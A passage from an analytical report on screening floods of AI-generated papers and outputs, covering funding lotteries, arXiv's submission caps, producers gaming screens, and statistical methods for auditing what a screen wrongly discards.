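When the outputs near the cutoff are too similar for any affordable review to separate, a team can choose among them at random. Fang and Casadevall propose a similar approach for research funding, in which reviewers identify the applications that deserve support and a lottery selects from those. They argue that reviewers can recognise weak applications but can't reliably rank strong ones. The low reliability of scores for strong grant proposals supports this argument.

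Gross and Bergstrom make a different argument, based on an economic model of contests. When few applicants can win, each has a reason to keep polishing the application, and their combined wasted effort can rival the value of the research the grants fund. A partial lottery weakens that incentive because once an application qualifies for the lottery, more polishing doesn't improve its chances.

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Experts decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws lots to choose which of those to fund. It wanted to reduce its assessors' workload and the scope for unconscious bias. Arguing for the trial, its vice-president Swain described the applications as a "consistently strong field".

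The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported signs of greater diversity among the winners, in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. Some of the change among winners may therefore come from who applied rather than from the draw. Neither result shows whether the funded research got better or worse.

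The main objection to a lottery is that it discards information. Haining Wang found that choosing by average score clearly beat drawing lots, even among rejected conference papers.

The loss in quality depends on how many applications enter the draw. Suppose a funder supports a fifth of its applications and the scores follow a bell curve. The funder could support the top 15% outright and draw lots among the next 10% for the remaining places. The funded work's average advantage in quality over an average application would then fall by only about 1.6%. If the funder drew lots among the whole top half instead, that advantage would fall by 43%. A narrow lottery, like the one the Swiss panels held for eight of 134 applications, therefore reduces quality very little. A lottery among everyone who passes a threshold can reduce it a lot if many applications pass and differ widely in quality.

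Lotteries make less sense for outputs that might do harm. At the cutoff between releasing and blocking, the two choices have the same expected loss, so drawing lots is no better than blocking every output there. A review that can find the fault is also most useful at that cutoff.

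## How producers respond to a screen, and limits on submissions

Tests of a screen normally use existing outputs, which nobody wrote with that screen in mind. Once passing the screen decides who gets published, funded or paid, producers have a reason to learn what passes and to keep trying. The screen can then become less accurate even though it hasn't changed.

### Learning what a screen rewards

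Suppose a journal receives 2,000 good papers and 8,000 poor ones, and its screen passes any paper with a tidy structure and a full reference list. At first, 80% of the good papers and 20% of the poor ones pass. Then people who write poor papers learn to add both features with AI, and the share of poor papers that pass rises to 70%.

| | Before authors adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers that pass | 1,600 | 1,600 |
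| Poor papers that pass | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| Good share of the papers that pass | 50% | 22% |
| Good papers that experts read, if they have time for 3,200 | 1,600 | 711 |

The screen still passes 80% of the good papers, so a journal that tracks only this figure won't notice a change. But the experts can't read all 7,200 papers that now pass. If they read a random 3,200, they miss 889 good papers that they would have read before. A rising pass rate is a warning sign, although it could also mean that the papers have improved.

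Patent filings provide some evidence of this kind of adaptation. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that after the European Patent Office introduced fees in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In the United States, extra claims cost money while extra length is close to free, and patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades. These applicants mostly had to rewrite by hand, but a language model can now rewrite a document to fit a formula in seconds.

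People can also mislead AI tools that vet research papers, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A sign of quality is harder to fake when producing it requires doing the work. For example, someone who knows exactly how a proof checker works still has to supply a valid proof, unless they exploit a loophole such as misstating the theorem.

### Trying again

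A poor output can also pass the screen by luck. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Attempts are not fully independent, because a screen with fixed rules gives the same output the same verdict every time, and a new version may keep the flaw that sank the old one. Language models are less consistent, as the gaze study showed, so a second attempt can succeed, mostly for outputs near the cutoff. The value of repeated attempts depends on how the 5% arises:

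| How the 5% arises | Chance of a pass in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every poor output has a 5% chance each time | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| Half have a 10% chance each time, the rest none | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| One in ten has a 50% chance each time, the rest none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in 20 always passes, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test that submits each output once can't distinguish these cases. Even in the last case, which looks the safest, a producer who discovers which outputs always pass can make more of them.

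Producers may also learn from each rejection. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, 20 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one pass. Detailed reasons for rejection help honest authors improve their papers, but they also speed up this learning.

### Limits at arXiv and elsewhere

An organisation can respond by reducing the number of submissions. A prominent example is arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears, though less thoroughly than journal reviewers would. In 2026 arXiv introduced three rules to protect the moderators' time.

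Since 21 January, someone posting in a field for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. A university email address used to be enough. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, says the rule is mostly intended to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones, 2026).

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, said a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as setting the same threshold. After the year ends, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept a banned author's papers before arXiv will take them.

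The high threshold protects honest authors from false accusations, but a careful producer can remove the evidence. If that means checking every reference, the paper improves a little, though it may still be worthless. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The condition for returning also passes some of the work to journals, which are themselves short of reviewers.

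Since 1 October, arXiv has let each person submit only two papers per calendar month, across all subjects. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on them (闻乐, 2026). This makes repeated attempts much slower. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, a submitter has about a 10% chance of success in a month and needs ten months to make 20 attempts. If rejections didn't count, the submitter could send a new paper as soon as arXiv turned one down, limited only by a 2024 rule allowing three active submissions at a time.

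The only measurement so far shows no sign that arXiv's author cap has slowed submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years averaged about 3% a month. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the cap.

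Total submissions may be the wrong measure of whether the cap works, however, because the cap still allows a very large total. At two papers each, 42,152 submissions require only 21,076 submitters. The cap is aimed at people who submit many papers. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, delaying other people's papers by days or weeks. Shorter delays and fewer requests for help would be better evidence that the cap works. In September, arXiv's staff and moderators had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

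For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI models, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. A pause like this works immediately and requires no identity checks, but it also excludes good papers on the subject.

Funders and software projects have taken similar steps. In 2025 NIH limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. They ended it in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Anyone can still report a flaw, but people have less reason to send in a guess. However, skilled people who searched for flaws partly for the money may stop looking.

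### How much time a limit could buy

Naito uses a simple model to calculate how long different measures can postpone overload. Reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If this workload grows by a fraction g each year, and capacity starts at s times the workload and stays fixed, overload arrives after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years. The table compares doubling capacity with halving the growth rate, starting from growth of 30% a year.

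| Capacity relative to load today | Years to overload | If capacity doubles | If growth falls to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 times | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 times | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Naito emphasises that doubling capacity adds the same 2.6 years however much spare capacity an organisation has, while halving growth roughly doubles the time before it runs out. Limits on submissions therefore suit an organisation with plenty of spare capacity, but one that is nearly full gains much more at first from extra reviewers.

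Naito then simulated three strategies with 100,000 random sets of assumptions. The third adds a score that estimates the burden of a submission from features anyone can count, such as its length and number of references. If a submission has a high score or exceeds the submitter's allowance, a person with a verified identity must spend extra time to submit it. In Naito's illustration, the person waits at an office for two hours or more per submission. Naito doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show that such a requirement is possible.

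| | Supervision only | With a limit per person | With the limit and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in capacity, as a share of the starting level | 10–20% | 5–13% | 2–8% |
| Growth in number of submissions | No limit | At most doubles | At most doubles |
| Initial cut in load from the score | None | None | 50–95%, fading to zero over 5–50 years |
| Median year of overload | 5 | 5 | 8 |

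In every case, the number of submissions would grow by 10–27% a year without a limit, and the time each one needs grows by 10–40%. Capacity grows more slowly under the second and third strategies because Naito assumes that running them takes resources from supervision. The third strategy outlasted supervision alone in 91% of the simulations, with a median gain of three years.

This result depends mostly on how well the score works, and nobody has tried using it. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the third strategy outlasts supervision alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito acknowledges that applicants might learn to beat the score in one or two years.

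The simulated organisations also start with between two and ten times the capacity they need. A journal that already rejects papers for lack of reviewers has no spare capacity, so it can't expect three extra years. Naito also finds that a limit alone prevents overload for all 30 simulated years if the time per submission stays constant. This follows from the same assumption, because submissions at most double and every organisation starts with at least twice the capacity it needs.

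The case for a simple limit is stronger than for the score. If a limit doesn't reduce supervision, it never does worse than supervision alone in the simulation. Where submissions grow by 50–100% a year, it lasts longer in about 80% of cases. Someone must still choose what experts read. Even with both the limit and the cost, 50% of demand exceeds capacity by year ten in the median simulation, compared with 82% under supervision alone.

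### Objections to limits

A cap most burdens honest people who produce a lot. Under a cap of two papers a month, an author who has four good papers in one month can hold two until the next with little harm, but an author who writes four every month will have a growing backlog. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output, but a cap applies even when the explanation is good.

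These measures give producers a reason to judge their own work before submitting it, although the measures themselves involve no assessment of its quality. If an author with six papers can rank them perfectly and submits the best two, those two will on average be almost one standard deviation better than the six as a whole. If the author can't tell which papers are better, choosing gains nothing, and good and bad papers are discarded alike. The case for these measures is therefore weakest for people who submit AI work they don't understand.

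A cost per submission works in a similar way. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, and good papers pass 60% of the time while poor ones pass 5%. Submitting a good paper is then worth $600 on average and submitting a poor one $50, so a $100 cost deters authors from submitting only the poor ones, provided they know which those are. If acceptance is worth $10,000, submitting a poor paper is worth $500, and the same cost no longer deters it. Costs therefore work best against people who send many submissions and expect little from each.

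A $100 fee is trivial for a company but may be too much for a student. Naito prefers to make applicants wait, because everyone has the same number of hours. But rich applicants can pay others to wait for them, and waiting would be harder for disabled people and those who live far from an office. Waivers would help, and Naito suggests limiting how many each person can use so that people can't use them to get around the rule.

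Endorsement burdens outsiders because it depends on whom an author knows. An *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher's complaint to arXiv about the rule. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, but arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. In arXiv's defence, an author needs endorsement only once per field and can post the paper elsewhere or send it to a journal. But outsiders' work may be the least familiar to a field's moderators, and the rule can stop them from seeing it. The researcher proposed a provisional route with internal review, which would be fairer but would use some of the time the rule saves.

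### One person with many AI agents

A cap per person still limits submissions when AI agents do the writing, as long as every submission needs a human submitter. Someone whose agents write 100 papers a month can submit two of them to arXiv, the same number as someone who writes without agents. As agents write more papers, the cap blocks a larger share of them.

The cap is easier to get around by adding people. As theHigherGeometer notes, a paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a group of ten can submit 20 papers a month. According to the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably rotate who submits among their co-authors. arXiv could count each paper against every author's allowance, but then a physicist in a collaboration that publishes three papers a month would exceed the cap even without writing any papers alone. A producer could also open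 accounts under false names. Endorsement makes that harder, so the two rules work better together.

Agents can also put more into each submission. arXiv's moderators complain about thin papers and studies split into several articles, so some merging would be welcome. But the cap saves no time if two long papers take as long to check as five short ones. A limit on total review hours would protect the moderators however long the papers were, though papers would wait longer whenever more work arrived than the moderators could handle.

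A cap on submissions also doesn't limit how many drafts someone can test beforehand. If the screen is a publicly available AI model, a person's agents can write 100 poor drafts and test them all on a copy. At a 5% pass rate, about five will pass, and the person can submit two of those. Both will get through if the screen's verdicts are consistent, whereas two untested drafts would have a 10% chance of at least one passing. An organisation can make this harder by using a screen that outsiders can't copy, or by having experts check some of the papers that pass.

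A company or laboratory that runs its own agents has more control, because it can match their output to the time its experts have. But if the agents write 100 reports and forward only the two they rate highest, they have screened out the other 98. The experts' workload looks manageable, but any good report among the 98 is lost unless someone keeps the rejected reports and checks a sample.

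## Measuring what a screen discards

The people who run a screen learn a lot about the worthless outputs it passes, because experts read them, but almost nothing about the good outputs it drops.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 outputs to find the good ones. The screen passes 1,000, and experts judge 150 of them (15%) to be good. The experts complain about the other 850, so the team raises the cutoff. From a similar batch, the screen now passes 500 outputs, of which 100 (20%) are good. The experts are happier, but the screen has discarded another 50 good outputs. The only visible sign of this loss is that the experts find fewer good outputs, which the team could easily blame on a weaker batch.

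In medicine this problem is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only one in ten of the patients with normal scans, so the five cancers they found imply about 50 among all 400. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so the scan's recall is about 57%.

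Research on algorithmic decisions calls this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. The company's records showed which borrowers had defaulted, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

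A screen that learns from expert verdicts can also keep repeating an early mistake. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that a model retrained only on the cases it accepts may never correct a mistaken rejection. If bad luck in the early data puts one type of case just below the cutoff, the model stops accepting such cases and gets no more evidence about them. A new screen should therefore start with a low cutoff. In the simplest model from *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), the best policy becomes stricter only as verdicts accumulate.

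### Reading a random sample of the discards

The direct remedy is for experts to read a random sample of what the screen discarded. With the original cutoff, the screen discards 9,000 outputs. Experts read 300 of them and find three good ones, or 1%, which implies that about 90 of the 9,000 are good. Another 150 good outputs passed the screen, so it caught 150 of about 240, a recall of about 63%.

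Three is a small number to build on. The 95% confidence interval for three finds in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 19 to 260 outputs, so recall could be anywhere from 37% to 89%. One or two finds more or fewer would change the estimate a lot:

| Good outputs found in 300 random discards | Estimated number wrongly discarded | 95% range | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
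| 1 | 30 | 1–166 | 83% | 47–99% |
| 3 | 90 | 19–260 | 63% | 37–89% |
| 6 | 180 | 66–387 | 45% | 28–69% |

If experts read 1,000 discards and found ten good ones, the range for recall would narrow to about 48–77%, but they would have doubled their reading.

A screen may still be discarding good outputs even if a sample of its discards contains none. If a share p of the discards is good, the chance that n random discards include no good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n as the upper limit on the rate of a complication that a surgeon has not yet seen in n operations, provided n is above 30. A team that finds no good outputs in 300 discards could still be losing 90 good outputs, or 1% of everything the screen discards. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical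 cancer study that reported 100% recall for a test after correcting for verification bias. The study found no missed cases, and a single one would have cut the recall to 70%.

The experts' own mistakes matter more than usual in an audit, because good discards are so rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula they use at the image-sharing site Pinterest to work out how labelling errors affect an estimate:

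measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the share of real cases the reviewer recognises, and f is the share of other items the reviewer mistakes for real cases. If the auditing experts recognise 80% of good discards and wrongly approve 0.5% of the rest, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.6%, or 57 good discards instead of 90. A second expert should check every apparent find, which takes little time when there are only three.

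Slow verdicts can bias the count the other way. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which explains how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, warns that real cases may take longer to verify. An expert can dismiss a nonsensical proof in minutes but may need weeks to confirm a promising one. A team that tallies its audit results before the slow verdicts arrive will count too few misses.

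### Sampling more heavily near the cutoff

Outputs just below the cutoff are more likely to be good than those far below it, so an audit can find more good discards by sampling more heavily there. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team counts each good discard it finds as one divided by that output's chance of selection. A good discard with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as 10 if the audit picks it and 0 if not, so on average it contributes 1/10 × 10 = 1. The same average holds for any chance above zero, so if every discard has some chance of selection, the total is an unbiased estimate of the number of good discards.

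Suppose 60 of the 90 good discards are among the 1,000 closest to the cutoff and the other 30 are among the remaining 8,000. The table compares ways of dividing 300 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure of 90.

| Reviews near the cutoff | Reviews further down | Good outputs the audit finds, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 267 | 3 | 50 |
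| 100 | 200 | 7 | 41 |
| 200 | 100 | 12 | 51 |
| 280 | 20 | 17 | 110 |

The design in the second row gives the most precise estimate. Each good output found near the cutoff counts as 10, and each one found further down counts as 40. The design in the last row finds the most good outputs but gives by far the worst estimate, because a single good output found further down would count as 400.

Liu derives the rule behind the second row, which is to sample items in proportion to the square root of their chance of being real cases. A discard near the cutoff is 16 times as likely to be good as one further down, so it should be four times as likely to enter the audit. Liu also recommends drawing between a tenth and half of the sample regardless of score, because people who upload forbidden videos learn to make ones that score low, and an audit based only on scores would stop sampling those.

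Pinterest samples this way every day. Dobi and colleagues report that risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. In their simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it almost three times as wide as moderate use did.

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check some of its labels. This makes large audits affordable. But if a team used the same model to screen outputs and to audit the discards, the audit would miss many of the outputs the screen had wrongly discarded. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

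### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have audited discarded documents for years. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company may search millions of files to find them. In an *elusion test*, its lawyers read a random sample of the files the search discarded. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required such a test in a dispute over the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The manufacturer objected that sampling would be expensive and burdensome. The judge replied that the manufacturer had offered no evidence of this, and that the sample would be small for a case of that size.

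The court used 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which is 12,000 documents in a pile of 600,000. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the corresponding sample of 2,399 documents became an "odd fixation" in the field. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that describing samples by their margin of error makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are.

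*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a July 2023 court order in a patent dispute, describes how the online seller Deal Genius searched its emails and handed over 54 documents. Deal Genius then read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The leftover pile later grew to 662,502 documents. Favro, who wrote the order and whom the court had appointed to settle disputes in the case, estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% range for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

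Even with an elusion rate as low as 0.08%, recall can be low or high. If the 54 documents were everything the searches had found, recall would be about 9%. Deal Genius had also produced more than 2,000 other documents late in the case, and if those count too, recall is closer to 80%.

O2COOL, the other party, then asked for one more search of the leftover pile, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. A random sample of 2,397 from a pile that size would miss all 28 about 90% of the time, so their absence from the elusion test's sample is not evidence that anything went wrong, though Favro took it as a reason to doubt the test. Favro's stronger criticism is that Deal Genius had kept two people's entire mailboxes in the pile, possibly including hundreds of thousands of emails that fell outside the case, which diluted the sample. Removing those emails first would have made the same 2,397 reviews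 more informative.

Random sampling showed that several hundred relevant documents were probably missing, but it was a very slow way to find them. All 28 documents reviewed in the targeted search were relevant, though that search could not show how many others remained. A team that finds three good outputs among its discards should look for what they have in common, then search the other discards for it.

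Similar figures from AI developers and journals are hard to find. Pinterest has published its method but keeps its absolute rates confidential. *Biological Conservation* came close to an audit when editors judged rejected papers again, and the two-tier proposal for journals includes random human checks of AI-reviewed papers.

### Estimating misses from two screens

A team can also estimate how many good outputs it has missed by running two screens on the same outputs. Let a be the number of good outputs that both screens pass, b the number that only the first passes, and c the number that only the second passes. If the screens' errors are independent, the second should pass the same share of good outputs whether or not the first passed them. The estimated number that both reject is then bc/a. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula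 to estimate how many deaths were absent from both official and church records.

The gaze study in the section on AI screens provides a test of the method because 316 of its records were known to be eligible. The counts for the first pair come from rounded percentages and may be off by one or two.

| Pair of screens | Both found | Only the first found | Only the second found | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
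|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer | 216 | 45 | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 247 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 40 |

The method works well for the first pair and fails badly for the second. The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed so often that the formula implies they found almost everything between them, but they had missed the same 40 records. The more errors two screens share, the more the formula overestimates how much they found. The same problem occurs in public health. *Legionnaires' disease*, a Belgian study that compared two lists of cases, warns that its estimate is probably too low because the laboratories behind one list also had a duty to report to the other.

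With only two screens, there is no direct way to test whether their errors are independent, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, though only one of the studies it reviewed did. For AI outputs, the third source should be as different as possible from the other two. If those are language models, for example, the third could be a human reader.

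*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimate to decide when reviewers can stop reading. A cautious version of the rule uses the 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate. This accounts for chance variation in sampling, but it cannot correct for errors that the screens share.

### Very rare outputs

These methods provide little information about outputs that occur once in 10,000. Suppose the team's batch contains one breakthrough and the screen drops it. A random audit of 300 of the 9,000 discards has a one-in-30 chance of including it. By the 3/n rule, experts would have to read 30,000 discards without finding a breakthrough to show that breakthroughs make up fewer than one in 10,000 discards. The team could reach that total by auditing 300 discards in each of 100 batches, provided the screen stayed the same throughout.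 Even then, the screen could still be losing 0.9 breakthroughs per batch, which is nearly all of them.

Because excellent outputs are rare, the team can plant known ones in the batch and count how many pass. If the screen passes 40 of 50, its recall on them is 80%, with a 95% range of 66–90%, and no expert has had to read poor outputs to measure it. However, the planted cases must resemble those that normally reach the screen. A famous theorem may be in a language model's training data, so the team should use results that are newer than the model. Planted faults also do little to reveal errors that the screen and the producer both tend to miss.

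Following discarded work over time can reveal a breakthrough that every reader missed, but it takes years and may judge the discards by a different standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, and researchers only watched the other 74 for signs of a clot. Some clots cause no visible trouble, so this weaker check makes the scan look more accurate than it is. Likewise, a good paper may earn few citations because a journal rejected it. A team can follow discarded AI outputs only if it keeps them. It can then search them whenever somebody else publishes an important result, to see whether the screen had already dropped it.

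Appeals use the knowledge of people who believe in a particular output. Each successful appeal identifies one output that the screen wrongly discarded, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of such mistakes. It can't be used to estimate the total, because authors who appeal are not a random sample and the most discouraged may never try. Most AI outputs also have no author to appeal for them.

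A team can also have experts judge every item in one batch, as the Volkswagen Foundation's trial did with a parallel process. This gives the best estimate of recall but is practical only for a small batch.

### Whether audits are worth the time

A random audit uses scarce expert time on outputs that are probably poor. In the worked example, experts reviewed 300 discards and found three good ones. If they had instead reviewed the 300 discards closest to the cutoff, where 6% are good, they would have found about 18, or about 15 more.

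The audit is worth doing if the team will use the screen many times. Over 50 batches, experts would review 50,000 outputs that passed, and one audit of 300 adds 0.6% to their work. If the audit leads to a change that saves nine of the 90 lost outputs in each later batch, those savings make up for the audit after two batches. The audit is a waste if no result would change how the team runs the screen, if the screen will run only once or twice, or if another laboratory will soon produce whatever the screen dropped.

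Audits take more work in most expert review than the legal cases suggest. A sample of 2,400 is 0.4% of 600,000 documents, and a lawyer may need only a minute or two to read an email. The same sample would be more than a quarter of the team's 9,000 discards, and each discard might take an expert hours to review. Such a team could audit 30 discards per batch, which would add 3% to the experts' reading and give a sample of 300 after ten batches.

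Comparing two screens takes fewer reviews than measuring either one. D'Amour explains that when a new system is compared with an existing one, the uncertainty comes only from cases that the old system rejected and the new one would accept. Suppose a new screen would pass 200 of the 9,000 discards and drop 200 of the outputs that the old one passed. Experts have already judged the outputs it would drop, so they need to read only the 200 it would newly pass. If they find 14 good outputs among those, and the dropped group contained eight, the new screen passes six more good outputs than the old one. Experts can skip the other 8,800 discards because both screens drop them, although any good outputs among them are still lost.

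## An estimate of what tiered review misses

Few organisations audit what their screens reject, so nobody can look up how much good work tiered review loses. A rough estimate needs only two numbers: the correlation between the screen's scores and the value of the outputs, and the share of outputs experts have time to read.

The method dates back to at least 1939, when the psychologists Taylor and Russell published tables of how many good employees a firm would get by hiring with an imperfect test. In 1951 the statistician Cochran worked out the theory for selection in several stages. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) applies similar mathematics to a journal that desk-rejects some papers before review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses it to simulate conference reviewing, with a model fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments.

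### The chance that a top output passes

Suppose the worth of outputs follows a bell curve, and let w be an output's worth in standard deviations above the average. The screen gives each output a score s, measured the same way, which has a correlation of ρ (rho) with worth. A screen with a ρ of 0 is a lottery, and one with a ρ of 1 makes no mistakes. The score is then

s = ρw + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is random error that also follows a bell curve. The experts' capacity fixes the pass rate, and the pass rate fixes the cutoff c. If half of the outputs pass, c is 0. If a tenth pass it is 1.28, and if a twentieth pass it is 1.64. An output passes when s is above c, which happens with probability

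Φ((ρw − c) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

The top 1% of outputs have a worth of at least 2.33 and average 2.67. With a ρ of 0.32, an output with a worth of 2.67 has an expected score of 0.32 × 2.67, or 0.85, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.95. If half of all outputs pass, this expected score is 0.9 error standard deviations above the cutoff, so the output has an 82% chance of passing. If only 5% pass, the expected score is 0.84 error standard deviations below the cutoff, and the chance falls to 20%. The table averages this probability over the top 1%.

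| ρ | Roughly as accurate as | Share of the top 1% dropped if half pass | If a fifth pass | If a tenth pass | If a twentieth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lottery | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.32 | An economics editor's first impression | 19% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.54 | One full conference review | 5% | 24% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.7 | Two or three full reviews | under 1% | 8% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.83 | Five or six full reviews | under 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 18% |

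The 0.32 is the estimate for editors at the four economics journals. The comparisons with full reviews come from Arbuzov and colleagues, who set the noise in a single simulated review so that two committees' average scores would correlate as closely as they did at NeurIPS in 2014. Their simulated committees agreed on about half of each other's accepted papers, as the real ones had. But they define quality as the judgement that reviewers share, while the 0.32 refers to citations, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

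A screen loses a larger share of good outputs than of outstanding ones. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated an AI check as accurate as one full review. When it passes half of all papers, it drops 22% of the top quarter, compared with 5% of the top 1% in the table.

### When volume grows tenfold

Suppose experts can read 5,000 outputs a year. If AI systems go from producing 10,000 outputs a year to 100,000, the share that can pass the screen falls from half to a twentieth. Even if the screen stays equally accurate, with a ρ of 0.32, the share of top outputs it drops rises from 19% to 80%. Keeping that share at 19% would require a ρ of about 0.83.

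That would be hard for a cheap check to achieve, and collecting more opinions may not be enough. Arbuzov and colleagues also consider the case where reviewers of the same paper share part of their error. With the amount of shared error they assume, averaging an unlimited number of reviews would give a ρ of only 0.82.

The number of top outputs experts read also matters, not just the share lost, and it depends on the quality of the new outputs. If the new outputs are as good as the old ones, experts read more top outputs than before, because there are ten times as many to choose from. If the new outputs are mostly worthless, they displace good ones from expert review. In the table, a top output is one that would have been in the best 1% of the original batch, and ρ is 0.32 throughout.

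| Situation | Top outputs in the batch | Top outputs that experts read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outputs | 100 | 81 |
| 100,000, with the new outputs as good as the old | 1,000 | 203 |
| 100,000, with no top outputs among the new ones, which score as well as the old | 100 | 20 |
| 100,000, with no top outputs among the new ones, which score one standard deviation lower | 100 | 51 |

An organisation looking for any good result might therefore welcome the extra volume in the second row, but anyone who wrote one of the original 100 top papers would be worse off in every row after the first.

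Some evidence supports the last row. At the journal *Organization Science*, submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that much of the increase came from manuscripts with signs of heavy AI assistance. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that editors were much more likely to desk-reject manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text. This suggests that editors could often tell the new papers from the old, though they may also have been rejecting a style of writing. Better models may produce papers that are harder to recognise, or better papers.

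The calculation also assumes that review capacity stays fixed. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of academic publishing, makes the same assumption and attributes much of its backlog and extreme desk-rejection rates to that assumption. Doubling the experts' capacity in the example would reduce the loss from 80% to 67%, so most of the top outputs would still go unread.

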